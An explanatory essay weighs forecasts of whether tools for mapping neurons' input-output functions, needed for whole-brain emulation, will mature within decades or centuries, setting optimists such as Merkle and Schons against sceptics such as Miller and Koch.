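# Can tools for mapping the brain's inputs and outputs mature within decades, or will they take centuries?

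## What has to be mapped, and with what tools

A brain works through neurons, cells that pass electrical and chemical signals to one another. Input-output mapping means finding out what each neuron in a piece of tissue or a whole brain sends out in response to what it receives. Anyone who wants to reproduce a brain on a computer needs this knowledge, because a wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but not what each one does with the signals it receives.

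Neuroscientists already have tools that do part of the job: electrodes, microscopes that film neurons at work, genetic methods that let light switch neurons on and off, and machines that slice and image preserved tissue. Some researchers expect these tools to supply the missing knowledge within decades. Others think the task is so large that it is more likely to take centuries. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if neighbouring work in neuroscience, hardware and software is included.

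### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A typical neuron has a tree of fine branches that collect signals, a cell body, and one long fibre, the axon, that carries signals away. The neuron maintains a small voltage across its membrane. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond that runs down the axon towards other cells. A neuron's spikes are much alike, so the information lies mostly in whether and when they occur. Beniaguev's doctoral thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023), therefore treats the spike as a binary signal, 0 or 1, that serves as both a neuron's output and its input.

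The axon meets other neurons at synapses. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter into a gap 20 to 30 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide, and the chemical shifts the voltage of the receiving neuron. Excitatory synapses push the voltage towards the threshold, while inhibitory synapses hold it back.

Some exceptions matter for mapping, because a full list of a neuron's inputs would have to include them. In the millimetre-long roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, Zanichelli and colleagues report that only a few neurons seem to spike, while others signal with smoothly varying voltages. Some neurons share current directly through pores called gap junctions. Many also release neuromodulators, chemicals that can spread beyond the synapse and change how other neurons respond for seconds or hours.

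### The input-output function

The input-output function of a neuron is the rule that gives its output for any pattern and history of inputs. For example, a toy neuron might follow this rule: each incoming spike raises the voltage by 4 units, the voltage halves every 10 milliseconds, and the neuron fires when the voltage reaches 10. Three spikes that arrive together lift the voltage to 12, so the neuron fires. If they arrive 20 milliseconds apart, the voltage rises to 4, falls to 1, rises to 5, falls to 1.25 and rises to 5.25, so the neuron does not fire. This neuron responds to inputs that arrive close together, and it would stay silent however long spikes kept coming 20 milliseconds apart.

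This neuron's voltage drops back to zero after a spike. Given that rule, the weight of each input, the speed of the leak and the height of the threshold define the neuron completely. Modellers call it a leaky integrate-and-fire unit and use it often. *The cyborg fly* (2026), which couples a computer model of a fruit fly's nervous system to a body, uses one for every neuron.

Real neurons may need much longer rules. Beniaguev trained an artificial neural network to reproduce the output of a detailed computer model of one large neuron from the cortex, the outer sheet of the brain, and needed five to eight layers for a good fit. In his thesis, Beniaguev attributes the complexity to the neuron's branching shape and its ion channels, particularly one type of receptor at the excitatory synapses. This suggests how complicated the rule might be but doesn't measure it in a living neuron, because the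 network was trained on a model. Researchers can also generate as many examples as they want from a model, but fewer from a living cell. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, a lay companion to the survey, says that a detailed digital neuron can easily have 50,000 adjustable parameters, and that the available data often can't determine them all.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) calls a neuron's input-output function "state-dependent", meaning the same inputs can produce different outputs depending, for instance, on which neuromodulators are present.

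### One neuron, a patch of tissue, a brain

Mapping a neuron means finding a rule that predicts its output for untested inputs. Mapping a patch of tissue also requires mapping the connections between neurons, and it is harder because many of the inputs come from outside the patch. The best-studied example is a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. The MICrONS consortium filmed about 75,000 of its neurons in the living animal, then imaged the preserved tissue, which held some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, or more than 4,000 synapses per neuron. Where an axon enters such a block from elsewhere in the brain, the map shows the synapse but not the neuron the axon belongs to, so modellers have to substitute something for the missing inputs. The Blue Brain Project, which built a model of 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex, injected noise in place of the missing excitatory inputs.

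Mapping a whole brain resolves most of these loose ends, leaving only the signals between the brain and the body. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as whole-brain if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons, which is how the term is used below. The same team's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, uses a stricter threshold of 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the volume.

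### Simulation and emulation

The survey distinguishes simulation from emulation, as Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom did in a 2008 roadmap for the field, though many writers use the two words interchangeably. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any means. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing their internal causes, down to a chosen level of detail.

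The survey's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. But it will most likely make up a plausible answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its author's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

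Whether a model counts as an emulation or only a simulation depends on the chosen level, and input-output mapping aims at the level of neurons. Suppose someone replaced every neuron in a brain model with an artificial network like Beniaguev's and wired these networks together as the real neurons are wired. Each network would only simulate a neuron, since nothing inside it would correspond to a membrane or a receptor. The whole would still be an emulation at the level of neurons, because each spike would arise from the same incoming spikes as in the brain.

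People disagree about whether that is deep enough, and the size of the task depends on the answer. The minimum on the survey's website is an accurate connectome (a map of all the neurons and the synapses between them), nearly all the neurons, a variety of cell types, neurons at least as detailed as the toy one above, and timing fine enough to capture individual spikes. A model can meet all of these requirements and still be inaccurate. Schons's working definition of a faithful emulation is stricter and adds neurons with several electrical compartments, the growth and pruning of connections, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body. Two researchers who give very different dates may be assuming different requirements.

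### Three routes to the functions

The most direct route is to measure inputs and outputs in living tissue, but recording alone can mislead. If neuron A always fires just before neuron B, A may drive B, or some other neuron may drive both with different delays. Experimenters therefore perturb the tissue by switching A on or off and watching whether B changes. Doing this for every pair of neurons would give an effectome, a map of how strongly each neuron causally influences each other one. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by Haspel and colleagues to determine the function of every neuron in *C. elegans* with such experiments. The proposal assumes thousands of hours of laboratory work for an animal with 300 neurons. A connectome also helps here, because it narrows down which neurons an experimenter must stimulate and watch together.

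Researchers can also start from dead tissue. They preserve the brain, image it finely enough to find the synapses, trace the neurons, and then infer from the anatomy what each neuron does. The inference can be very simple. In *The cyborg fly*, the strength of a connection is the number of synapses times a fixed weight, and its sign, excitatory or inhibitory, comes from a prediction of the neurotransmitter. The work used connectomes of two flies. The female's has 155,858 neurons and 41.8 million synapses; the male's has 166,700 neurons and 124 million synapses. Because the two nervous systems are nearly equal in size, the threefold gap in synapses is probably due more to how the mapping projects detected synapses than to the flies themselves. Any such difference carries over into connection strengths calculated from synapse counts. On the female's map, the response of a feeding neuron to sugar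 came out about half as large as on an older map of a fly brain. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009), an earlier paper on the worm's wiring, cautions that wiring diagrams may not be enough to understand what a nervous system does, though they are probably necessary.

The remaining route combines living and preserved tissue. Researchers record the neurons of a small animal or sample while it is alive, then preserve and map the same tissue, so that they have both the recorded behaviour and the structure of each neuron. With enough such pairs, they can try to learn which structural features predict which input-output function, and apply this to a larger brain for which they have only the structural map. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend this strategy for mammals because light scatters in deep tissue and they see no foreseeable way to record every neuron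 in a mouse at once, whereas researchers can image preserved tissue for as long as they need. The strategy depends on the relationship between structure and function carrying over from a fly to a mouse, or from one cubic millimetre of cortex to the rest of the brain. The survey lists inferring function from structure among the field's unsolved problems.

### What the tools do

In living tissue, electrodes record voltage changes in nearby neurons fast enough to detect single spikes. A patch clamp, a fine glass pipette sealed onto a cell, measures and controls that cell's voltage precisely, but only for one or a few cells at a time. Calcium imaging films neurons that glow when active. It covers many cells but is usually too slow to separate single spikes. Voltage imaging films neurons whose glow follows their membrane voltage. It is fast enough for spikes but so far works for fewer cells and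 shorter times. Optogenetics makes neurons respond to light, so experimenters can switch them on or off. Hospital scanners are of little use here. Functional MRI covers the entire human brain, but it tracks blood oxygen, and according to Schons each point in the image averages tens of thousands of neurons over one to three seconds.

Electron microscopy is the standard tool for preserved tissue. It images thin slices in enough detail to show synapses, but gives little information about the molecules in them. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can resolve synapses, and it lets researchers label their molecules. X-ray microscopy can image much thicker pieces, so it requires less slicing, but it is at an earlier stage of development. Software then traces each neuron through the images, and people correct its errors in a step called proofreading.

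Patch-seq belongs partly to both groups. It records the electrical responses, shape and active genes of single cells from tissue outside the body. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* lists it among the ways to link a cell type, which a map of preserved tissue might identify, to that type's electrical behaviour.

### Five nervous systems

Most of the evidence comes from four species of laboratory animal, though the goal is mainly to map the human brain. The figures below are rounded from Zanichelli and colleagues.

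| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | 0.002 cubic mm (whole body) |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | 0.08 cubic mm |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | 0.04 cubic mm |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 420 to 460 cubic mm |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 1,200 cubic cm |

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, but its brain has about 11,000 times the volume. Neuron count matters most for recording or stimulating every cell, and volume matters most for slicing and imaging all the tissue, so moving from fly to mouse is a larger increase in scale for imaging than for recording or stimulation.

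Besides having few neurons, the worm has neurons that are identifiable and consistent from one animal to the next, so experimenters can pool data from many worms. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* notes this consistency and counts 302 neurons. Nobody can match the 70 million neurons of one mouse to those of another.

### What would count as mature

From here on, tools count as mature if they can supply, at an affordable cost and within a working lifetime, the data for a whole-brain model that predicts responses it was not fitted to.

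There is no exact cutoff for what counts as "payable", but two estimates can serve as comparisons. Schons estimates that the world spent about $8 billion on basic neuroscience over ten years, excluding medical research on the brain. The survey's estimate for a comprehensive mouse programme ranges from $100 million to billions of dollars. The limit of a working lifetime rules out methods that would succeed in principle but take three hundred years to map one brain.

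The demand for prediction is the strictest part, and the toy neuron shows why it is needed. Suppose experimenters had recorded the neuron only while its inputs arrived 20 milliseconds apart, so that it never fired. Models with thresholds of 6, 10 or 20 would all fit those recordings perfectly. Their predictions would differ only when several inputs arrived together, which the recordings never included. A brain model with billions of adjustable numbers has far more room for such errors. Zanichelli and colleagues would test models against neural activity that was not used to fit them, against responses to deliberate perturbations, and against behaviour once the model controls a simulated body. A model would pass the proposed "embodied" Turing test for behaviour if observers could not tell its movements from those of the real animal. Schons wrote in October 2025 that every existing brain model,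 including the worm's, fails this test.

A forecast date means little unless it specifies the animal. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and about 2,700 times the volume, so tools with just enough capacity for a mouse would need that capacity to double another ten or eleven times. The available methods also differ. Calcium imaging, voltage imaging and optogenetics generally require genetic changes to the neurons, and according to the survey, optical recording of single neurons is not currently viable in people. Electrodes reach only a tiny part of a human brain. Forecasts for humans therefore rely almost entirely on preserved tissue and on rules learned in other species, while forecasts for mice can also use large recordings from the animal itself. Schons's remark that whole-brain recording in mice may not arrive until late this century, if at all, applies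 only to that animal and to recording from living tissue.

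## The case for decades

People who expect input-output mapping within decades argue that the task has a fixed size, that the steps already work on a small scale, and that the scale is growing fast. They don't claim that today's tools are good enough. Their argument has five premises, which come from several writers over almost forty years.

1. The brain is finite and its parts repeat. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox, made the count in *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989): a human brain contains about 1.3 × 10²¹ cubes of tissue 10 nanometres wide. The kinds of object in microscope images of it are, he wrote, "modest in number". Boyden, in *Tools for Analyzing, Repairing, and Simulating the Brain*, hopes for "a list of the fundamental building blocks of the brain". Edward Boyden is a neuroscientist at MIT who helped invent expansion microscopy.

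2. The tools improve exponentially. Merkle assumed that computing would get cheaper by "a factor of 100 or more per decade". Boyden points to DNA sequencing, often a kind of imaging in the end, which is "getting cheaper faster than Moore's law", the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 in the first worm connectome and costs about $100 in recent projects on small animals.

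3. Many machines can share the work. Merkle's plan for a human brain had 1,000 electron microscopes working side by side for three years.

4. Small brains allow cheap tests. Merkle wanted to start at once on something like a fruit fly, because the lessons "can be applied almost directly to a more ambitious effort".

5. The task requires no new physics. Merkle considered "only evolutionary improvements in current technologies". Schons describes the obstacles to mapping a brain's wiring as "primarily ones of scale, cost, and labor".

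If all five premises hold, only money and time stand in the way, and the second premise reduces the need for both.

Two of the premises need qualifying. One is the third, which applies to preserved tissue but not to a living brain, because a living brain can't be cut into blocks and shared among laboratories. In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2025), Boyden and the neuroscientist Konrad Körding themselves give this as a reason to begin with the worm.

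The part of the first premise about finiteness is certain, but the part about repetition is less so. Merkle considered mapping one sample from each region of the brain and assuming that the rest of the region was similar, but decided against it because samples would miss specific long-range connections and because experience shapes each adult brain. Boyden and Körding also note that transistors come in a few types while neurons have many parameters. A more defensible premise is that neurons differ but consist of the same molecular parts, and that each part behaves in much the same way wherever it occurs.

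### Forecasts from 1988 to 2008

Some of the best-known early dates are for computers, not brain maps. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Mind Children* in October 1988 and adapted it for an article, *After Life* (1989). He started from the retina, which has about a million output fibres, each carrying about ten results a second. A computer vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one such result, so the retina does the work of a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume. As a compromise, Moravec multiplied the retina's figure by 10,000 and arrived at 10 trillion instructions a second for the brain.

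The price of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years. On that trend, a supercomputer would reach the target in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) gives the book's predicted date as about 2020 or 2030, for a machine costing $10,000.

The supercomputer forecast was, if anything, cautious. Several machines could do more than 10 trillion operations a second by the early 2000s. They didn't produce a map of a brain, because a fast computer doesn't reveal what any neuron does. Moravec's target also rose, from one trillion operations a second in 1974 to 100 trillion in a later book.

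*After Life* also contains an early description of input-output mapping. A robot surgeon lays a hand that "bristles with microscopic machinery" on a patient's exposed brain. Sensors in the hand measure the chemistry and spikes in the top few millimetres, and the surgeon writes a program that models this layer. The program receives copies of the signals that reach the real tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until its output matches the tissue's. As a further test, electrodes let the program briefly take over from the tissue. Once the patient is satisfied that nothing feels different, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next. Moravec gave no date for the hand, and he assumed that the surgeon would already have "a comprehensive understanding of human neural architecture".

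Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on technology, also predicted dates for hardware milestones. Around 1992, in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, he expected a personal computer to match the brain's processing capacity in 2012 and its memory in 2019, and to simulate 10,000 brains at once by 2040. His target was 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 2,000 times Moravec's figure in *Mind Children*. Neither number shows how anyone would find the values to load into the machine.

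Merkle did estimate when the mapping would be possible. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 100 nanometres across, so he assumed that following them would require a resolution of 10 nanometres. A clear image would need about 48,000 electrons for each 10-nanometre cube of tissue, or about 6 × 10²⁵ for the whole brain. Delivering them over three years would take a current of a tenth of an ampere. One electron microscope could supply about a thousandth of that, so Merkle calculated that the job would need 1,000 microscopes, at half a million dollars each. Analysing the images would have cost $340 billion at the prices of the time, but only $34 million twenty years later if computing became a hundred times cheaper every decade. Merkle concluded that the technology of the next ten to twenty years and about a billion dollars would be enough, though in his abstract he more cautiously described the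 complete analysis as "only a few decades away".

Nobody had mapped a human brain by 2009, twenty years after Merkle's 1989 estimate. He had overestimated how fast microscopes would image tissue. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds research, worked out what a mouse connectome would take. Schons reports that the plan had 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, which comes to about 4.5 cubic millimetres per microscope per year. Merkle's estimate required 450 cubic millimetres, about 100 times as much. His rate depended on stages that could sweep tissue continuously past the beam, which nobody had yet designed.

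Proofreading was the bigger expense in the Wellcome plan, at $7 billion to $21 billion, compared with $200 million to $300 million for imaging. Merkle had seen this difficulty. He knew that computers would one day trace neurons, because people could do it, but he admitted that he couldn't tell from this whether the wait would be "a few years or a few centuries". He was still optimistic because of early research on automated tracing.

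Merkle's project would also have produced less than an input-output map. It would have stored each neuron as a "stick figure" with its branches, type and synapses, using about 100 bits for each synapse. He expected chemical stains to show where ion channels and receptors lie, which would give clues to function. He didn't discuss the subject further because treating it properly would have doubled the length of the paper.

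In their 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom thought human brain emulation possible before the middle of the century if models of neurons' electrical behaviour turned out to be detailed enough. Emulations of simple mammals would come one or two decades earlier.

### Measuring the living brain

In one version of the case, neuroscientists will do roughly what Moravec's surgeon does and measure the neurons while they work. In June 2012 Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, and several colleagues proposed a Brain Activity Map in the journal *Neuron*. They wanted physicists, chemists, nanoscientists and biologists to build tools that could record and control the electrical activity of entire brain circuits. The BRAIN Initiative, a US government programme, grew out of the proposal and began with more than $100 million in 2014.

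Yuste and Church (2014) argue in *The New Century of the Brain* that wiring diagrams are not enough. Researchers had had the worm's diagram for almost thirty years and still couldn't say how its connections produce feeding or mating. Yuste and Church compare recording one neuron at a time to trying to follow a film by watching a single pixel, because a perception or a memory probably depends on the joint activity of hundreds or thousands of neurons.

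They described several candidate tools. Engineers might stack electrode arrays in three dimensions, and chemists might improve the dyes used in voltage imaging. Later, each neuron might record its own activity on a "molecular ticker tape". An enzyme inside the cell would copy a known strand of DNA and make mistakes whenever calcium rushed in, as it does when the neuron fires. Researchers could read the mistakes afterwards, and wouldn't need to get light or wires to every cell during the experiment.

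Yuste and Church estimated that, with an intensive effort, researchers might be able to image and control "a large number" of the fly's neurons within perhaps five years, and that instruments for the brain of an awake mouse might take up to ten. Both estimates depended on sustained work by a large team from several disciplines, and on the BRAIN Initiative keeping its focus on tools. They feared that the initiative might turn into a "composite wish list" for the whole of neuroscience.

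The ten years ended in 2024. According to Schons, optical methods can now record up to a million neurons at once, about 1.4 percent of the 70 million in a mouse's brain, and nobody has yet recorded every neuron in the brain of any adult animal. Yuste and Church didn't say how much of the mouse brain the instruments would cover, so their forecast isn't plainly wrong, but it hasn't come true if they meant the whole brain.

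Dean, Ahanonu and colleagues were more guarded about existing tools in their 2013 survey, *On the Technology Prospects and Investment Opportunities for Scalable Neuroscience*. They thought that current methods would "fall short in scaling" to the whole brains of awake animals. They placed their hopes in nanotechnology and synthetic biology (the engineering of living cells), which they expected to scale well but which posed "formidable engineering challenges". The survey sorted candidate technologies into those that might deliver in one to two years, two to five, or five to ten. For the middle period, they expected insights into circuits of thousands of cells, and for the last, nanoscale sensors and communication networks.

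So the living-brain version relied on exponential growth in tools that nobody had yet built. Devices inside the brain face limits on power, heat and space that computer chips on a bench do not. Schons, otherwise an optimist, doesn't expect whole-brain recording in mammals soon.

### Mapping preserved tissue and inferring the rest

The other version, stated most fully in Boyden's programme, needs exhaustive measurement only in small animals. Experimenters would record and perturb the neurons of a living worm or larval zebrafish, then preserve its brain and map the wiring and molecules. Next they would work out what each molecule contributes, either by testing it in cultured cells or by using machine learning to match each neuron's molecules to its recorded behaviour. They would then put the results into equations for a simulated brain and check the simulation's predictions in living animals.

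Boyden would use simulations to pick out the few experiments worth doing, because there are too many to run them all. In a network of 100,000 neurons, stimulating every possible sequence of five would take about 10²⁵ experiments, even if the timing of the stimulation never varied. Imaging doesn't have this problem, since doubling the amount of tissue only doubles the work.

A small precedent is the cluster of a few dozen neurons that controls stomach movements in the crab, which is among the best-understood circuits in neuroscience. Data on its wiring, molecules and electrical signals were together enough to build models whose predictions experimenters could test. Boyden argues that even a failed model of a larger brain would be useful, because the cells or stimuli it got wrong would indicate what kind of data was missing.

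Forecasters rely on a method that Boyden and Körding describe, but the two give no date themselves for reaching a human brain. They write that the methods might scale "perhaps someday even" to a human brain, and that the journey will be long.

Schons thinks that researchers could now map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, although later in the essay he puts the cost of the first one in the "low hundreds of millions". In 2023 he found the idea of brain emulation "absurd", mainly because of the Wellcome Trust's estimate for the mouse, which included a schedule of up to 17 years. Three developments changed his mind. Expansion microscopy can now enlarge tissue twentyfold. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, has developed protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour. And PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google Research, reduces human proofreading by a factor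 of about 80. If that reduction held across a whole mouse brain, it alone would cut the Wellcome Trust's proofreading estimate to between about $90 million and $260 million, roughly the same as the cost of imaging.

He finds it plausible that a human brain will run on a computer "in the next few decades". His more detailed estimates, which he labels optimistic, are these:

| Brain emulation | Date | Cost | Margin of error |
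|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | 2029 to 2034 | about $100 million | not stated |
| Mouse | 2030s | about $1 billion | ten times the cost, ten more years |
| Human | late 2040s | tens of billions of dollars | ten times the cost, 20 to 50 more years |

Adding the full margin puts the human date in the late 2090s. The forecast for mice and people also assumes that an accurate emulation of a small brain comes first. The result would be a generic brain assembled from many individuals' data, without any particular person's memories.

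The forecast also assumes that prices will keep falling. Schons extrapolates that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion with today's equipment, but he expects the whole emulation, including the connectome, to cost tens of billions. He expects AI to greatly speed up some steps, but the forecast doesn't assume that it will speed up all of them. He doubts that the gains will multiply across a long chain of laboratory work in which chemistry and physics limit the speed.

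According to a May 2026 article published by the Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, scientists now regard human brain emulation as a matter of "when, not if", and it is "likely a few decades away". It would require a dedicated data centre, an unprecedented amount of money, and a way to infer what some neurons do from their connections and molecules.

This isn't a second, independent forecast, because the article presents the survey that Schons led, and Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute is one of the survey's authors. The agreement between the late 2040s and Sandberg and Bostrom's "before mid-century" is slightly stronger evidence. If forecasters were simply always optimistic, and kept putting the date the same number of years away, it would have slipped by 18 years between 2008 and 2026. Instead, it has stayed roughly the same, whereas Merkle's date slipped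 by about four decades.

### The premise that matters most

The dates come from the second premise, exponential improvement, but the case as a whole depends most on the first, particularly the claim that the brain's parts repeat.

If neurons with the same molecules in the same arrangement respond in the same way, experimenters could measure a limited number of living neurons, learn how molecular arrangement determines response, and infer the other neurons' functions from preserved tissue. The other premises are strongest for preserved tissue, since many machines can share the work and the cost per neuron has fallen a long way.

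If neurons that look alike under every available stain still respond differently, researchers would have to measure each one in a living brain. They can't divide a living brain among machines, and current methods reach about one mouse neuron in seventy. Faster microscopes would complete the wiring diagram sooner, but the input-output functions would still be missing.

Schons calls inferring activity from structure and molecules "speculative" and acknowledges that an accurate model of a neuron might require hundreds of different molecular labels instead of a few. He also thinks researchers have explored the question surprisingly little. Studies large enough to show what data a mammal's brain would require would probably cost tens of millions of dollars each, a small fraction of his cost estimate for a mouse brain.

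## The case for centuries

Sceptics doubt that the brain has few kinds of parts and that these parts behave alike, and the case for decades depends on both. They argue that the brain has too many parts, each with too many possible states, to map within decades. They add that the parts interact, so knowledge of one doesn't carry over to the next, and that the tissue changes while researchers measure it. They also point out that better tools have often revealed more to measure.

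The size of the task alone is a weak argument for centuries if the tools improve exponentially. If their capacity doubles every two years, a task a thousand times larger than expected takes only 20 years longer. Adding two centuries would require a task about 10³⁰ times larger. Anyone who predicts centuries therefore has to believe that growth will be much slower, that the work multiplies with each added part, or that mapping needs a measurement today's tools can't make.

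### Miller's argument

Kenneth Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University who models brain circuits, put the sceptical case in the *New York Times* in October 2015. Kurzweil had predicted that people would be able to upload their minds by 2045. Miller saw no reason in principle why a brain could not be emulated, but he expected it only "in the very far future".

Miller wrote that the best anyone had done was to find the connections in a speck of brain tissue about 12 thousandths of a millimetre across, with 1,700 synapses. A human brain has more than a hundred billion times as many. Nobody had a realistic estimate of how long a brain-size connectome, or wiring diagram, would take, he wrote, adding, "My wild guess: centuries." Both Freethought Blogs' *We’ll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015) and BioEdge's *Mind the gap* quote those words. The guess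 covers only the wiring diagram. For uploading a mind, Miller referred only to a civilisation "perhaps thousands or even millions of years from now".

The guess about wiring now looks too pessimistic. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex that the MICrONS consortium imaged contains 523 million synapses, about 300,000 times as many as Miller's example. Another increase of roughly that size would reach the human total, so researchers covered about half the distance, measured in doublings, in ten years. The second half could be much slower, since counting synapses in images is easier than proofreading the neurons they belong to, but it would have to take at least ten times as long to last centuries.

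Miller also argued that, however fast imaging becomes, a connectome might give the average strength of a synapse, but the actual strength changes with use. Each signal that passes can sharply raise or lower it over milliseconds to tens of seconds. Learning alters both the strength and the pattern of these short-term changes over minutes to years, and the details differ from synapse to synapse. Miller compared giving a synapse a single fixed strength to describing air traffic only by the average number of flights between each pair of airports.

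The toy neuron from earlier fires when three spikes of 4 units each arrive together. Suppose instead that the three spikes arrive in quick succession through one synapse that weakens with each spike, so they add 4, 2 and 1. The voltage reaches 7 at most, below the threshold of 10, and the neuron does not fire. A wiring diagram could show the same synapse in both cases.

Miller also argued that some synapses change more easily than others. According to current theories of memory, a synapse's past activity affects how easily the next experience can alter it. Without this control, people would either lose their memories quickly or have great difficulty forming new ones. A complete input-output function would then have to include a rule for how the function itself changes.

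### The Brain Preservation Foundation's reply

The Brain Preservation Foundation, which runs a prize for preserving whole brains, answered Miller in *Why Brain Emulation is Coming Sooner Than Many Think*. In it, the foundation's president, Kenneth Hayworth, compares emulation to a moon shot that would require large resources over decades.

The foundation is most convincing on preservation. Miller thought it would be a very long time before anyone could preserve a brain in sufficient detail. The foundation pointed to two new methods, one by Robert McIntyre and one by Shawn Mikula. It also described a technique in which chemicals pumped through the blood vessels lock the molecules of neurons in place within minutes of death. If this works throughout a human brain, it also answers the objection that the brain keeps changing, at least for researchers who work on dead tissue. The foundation admitted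 it was still an open question whether the methods keep all the molecular detail that matters. Researchers would also have to learn to tell from a preserved synapse's structure how the next spike would have affected it.

The foundation argued that the brain probably doesn't rely on individual molecules, because it is noisy and has a lot of redundancy. That is a good answer to anyone who wants the position of every molecule, but it is less useful against Miller, because a synapse's response could depend on how many receptors it has without depending on where each one sits.

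Miller's argument about synaptic strength concerned what a connectome would reveal. The foundation pointed out in response that the Blue Brain Project's models include hundreds of aspects of a neuron instead of "a single fixed strength", but that only shows what a program can represent. A program can easily have a setting for how fast each synapse weakens with use. Someone still has to find the value, and on Miller's figures a human brain has at least 170 trillion synapses. The foundation also said that future models could include hormones, neuromodulators and learning. They could, but Miller had already granted that emulation was possible.

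The foundation based its argument about speed on exponential gains in computing and on new funding, including the European Union's Human Brain Project. Computing wasn't the obstacle Miller had described. His guess was about connectomes, and the foundation gave no rate of progress for them. Their growth since 2015 answers Miller better than anything in the foundation's essay.

The foundation also asked what an emulation is for. Someone who mainly wants to keep their memories might accept a "species average" for other parts of the brain. This would also make mapping easier, because researchers could measure an average function once, using many animals, and reuse it. But it is hard to know which parts can be averages. Ten years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still described which biological details an emulation needs as a central, unresolved question.

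### Koch's ten million years

Christof Koch, then chief scientific officer of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, made a more mathematical argument in *Modular Biological Complexity* (*Science*, 2012). He was responding to claims that computers would be able to simulate a whole human brain within a decade. Living systems, he wrote, consist of large numbers of very different components that interact over distances from nanometres to metres and times from microseconds to years. To understand such a system completely, researchers would have to probe a large fraction of these interactions. A gas is easier to understand because its atoms are all alike and one set of rules covers every collision.

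The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar explained Koch's calculation in Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*. Koch used the Bell number, the number of ways to divide a set into groups. Three parts can be divided in five ways: all separate, all together, or any one apart from the other two. Ten parts can be divided in 115,975 ways. For a visual cortex with 2 million neurons, Koch estimated that working through the possibilities would take about 10 million years, even if technology kept improving at the pace of Moore's law.

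The same method gives a time for a single synapse, whose sending side has about 1,000 kinds of protein. When technology improves exponentially, the wait depends on how many digits the Bell number has. The Bell number has about 9.6 million digits for 2 million neurons and 1,928 digits for 1,000 proteins. Reducing Koch's 10 million years in the same proportion gives about 2,000 years.

These figures assume that every possible grouping might matter and that someone has to check each one. If only pairs of proteins interacted, there would be 499,500 pairs to test, a large but ordinary programme. Koch himself suggested reducing the number of groupings by borrowing a method from engineers, who group a circuit's components into modules and then consider only how the modules affect one another. Suppose the 1,000 proteins formed 100 modules of ten, these formed ten larger modules, and those ten made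 up the synapse. Researchers would then have 111 sets of ten parts to study, with about 13 million groupings in total.

Some evidence suggests that synapses are at least partly modular. *Overcrowding in neuronal synapses* describes a model of an average synapse with 300,000 protein molecules, focusing on the recycling of vesicles, the small sacs that hold neurotransmitter. Proteins involved in the same step of recycling occur in closely matched numbers, but these numbers range from about 150 copies to more than 20,000 across steps. Many proteins may also matter little. In a 2004 review quoted in BioNumbers' *Number of proteins that function in the presynaptic nerve terminal*, the neuroscientist Thomas Südhof asked which of them are important and which are "only bystanders".

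Less encouragingly, the Sanger Institute's *UnMASCing Machines in the Brain* reports that the proteins of the synapse form a densely connected network. Modules are harder to tell apart in a dense network, and Jogalekar worried that they might also change from one moment to the next.

Input-output mapping also doesn't always require knowing how a synapse works inside. An experimenter can send trains of spikes into a synapse and measure the voltage on the other side without knowing what any of its proteins do. The proteins matter most to people who want to infer the synapse's response from preserved tissue, and even they need only the proteins that predict that response.

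Koch's calculation therefore shows that nobody will understand a brain by checking every combination. It doesn't show how long a more selective approach would take, and he called the task "very difficult", not impossible. He was still cautious seven years later, saying in the Allen Institute's *Can we understand our own brains?* (2019), "We don’t even understand the brain of a worm."

### Better tools and longer lists

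In The Transmitter's *Neuroscience needs single synapse studies*, a researcher who has worked on synapses since 1989 says that, until a few years ago, he and others in his field wrongly assumed that the excitatory synapses of mammals were more or less uniform. Newer methods for cataloguing synaptic proteins showed that these synapses differ in the amount of each protein, in the chemical changes to the proteins, and in how the proteins fit together. These differences weaken the premise that the brain's parts repeat.

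The list of proteins has grown as well. *The uncharted molecular language of the brain*, from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, reports that a group there used a more sensitive method and identified 4,439 synaptic proteins. Of these, 1,466 were in the vesicles, three times more than were previously known.

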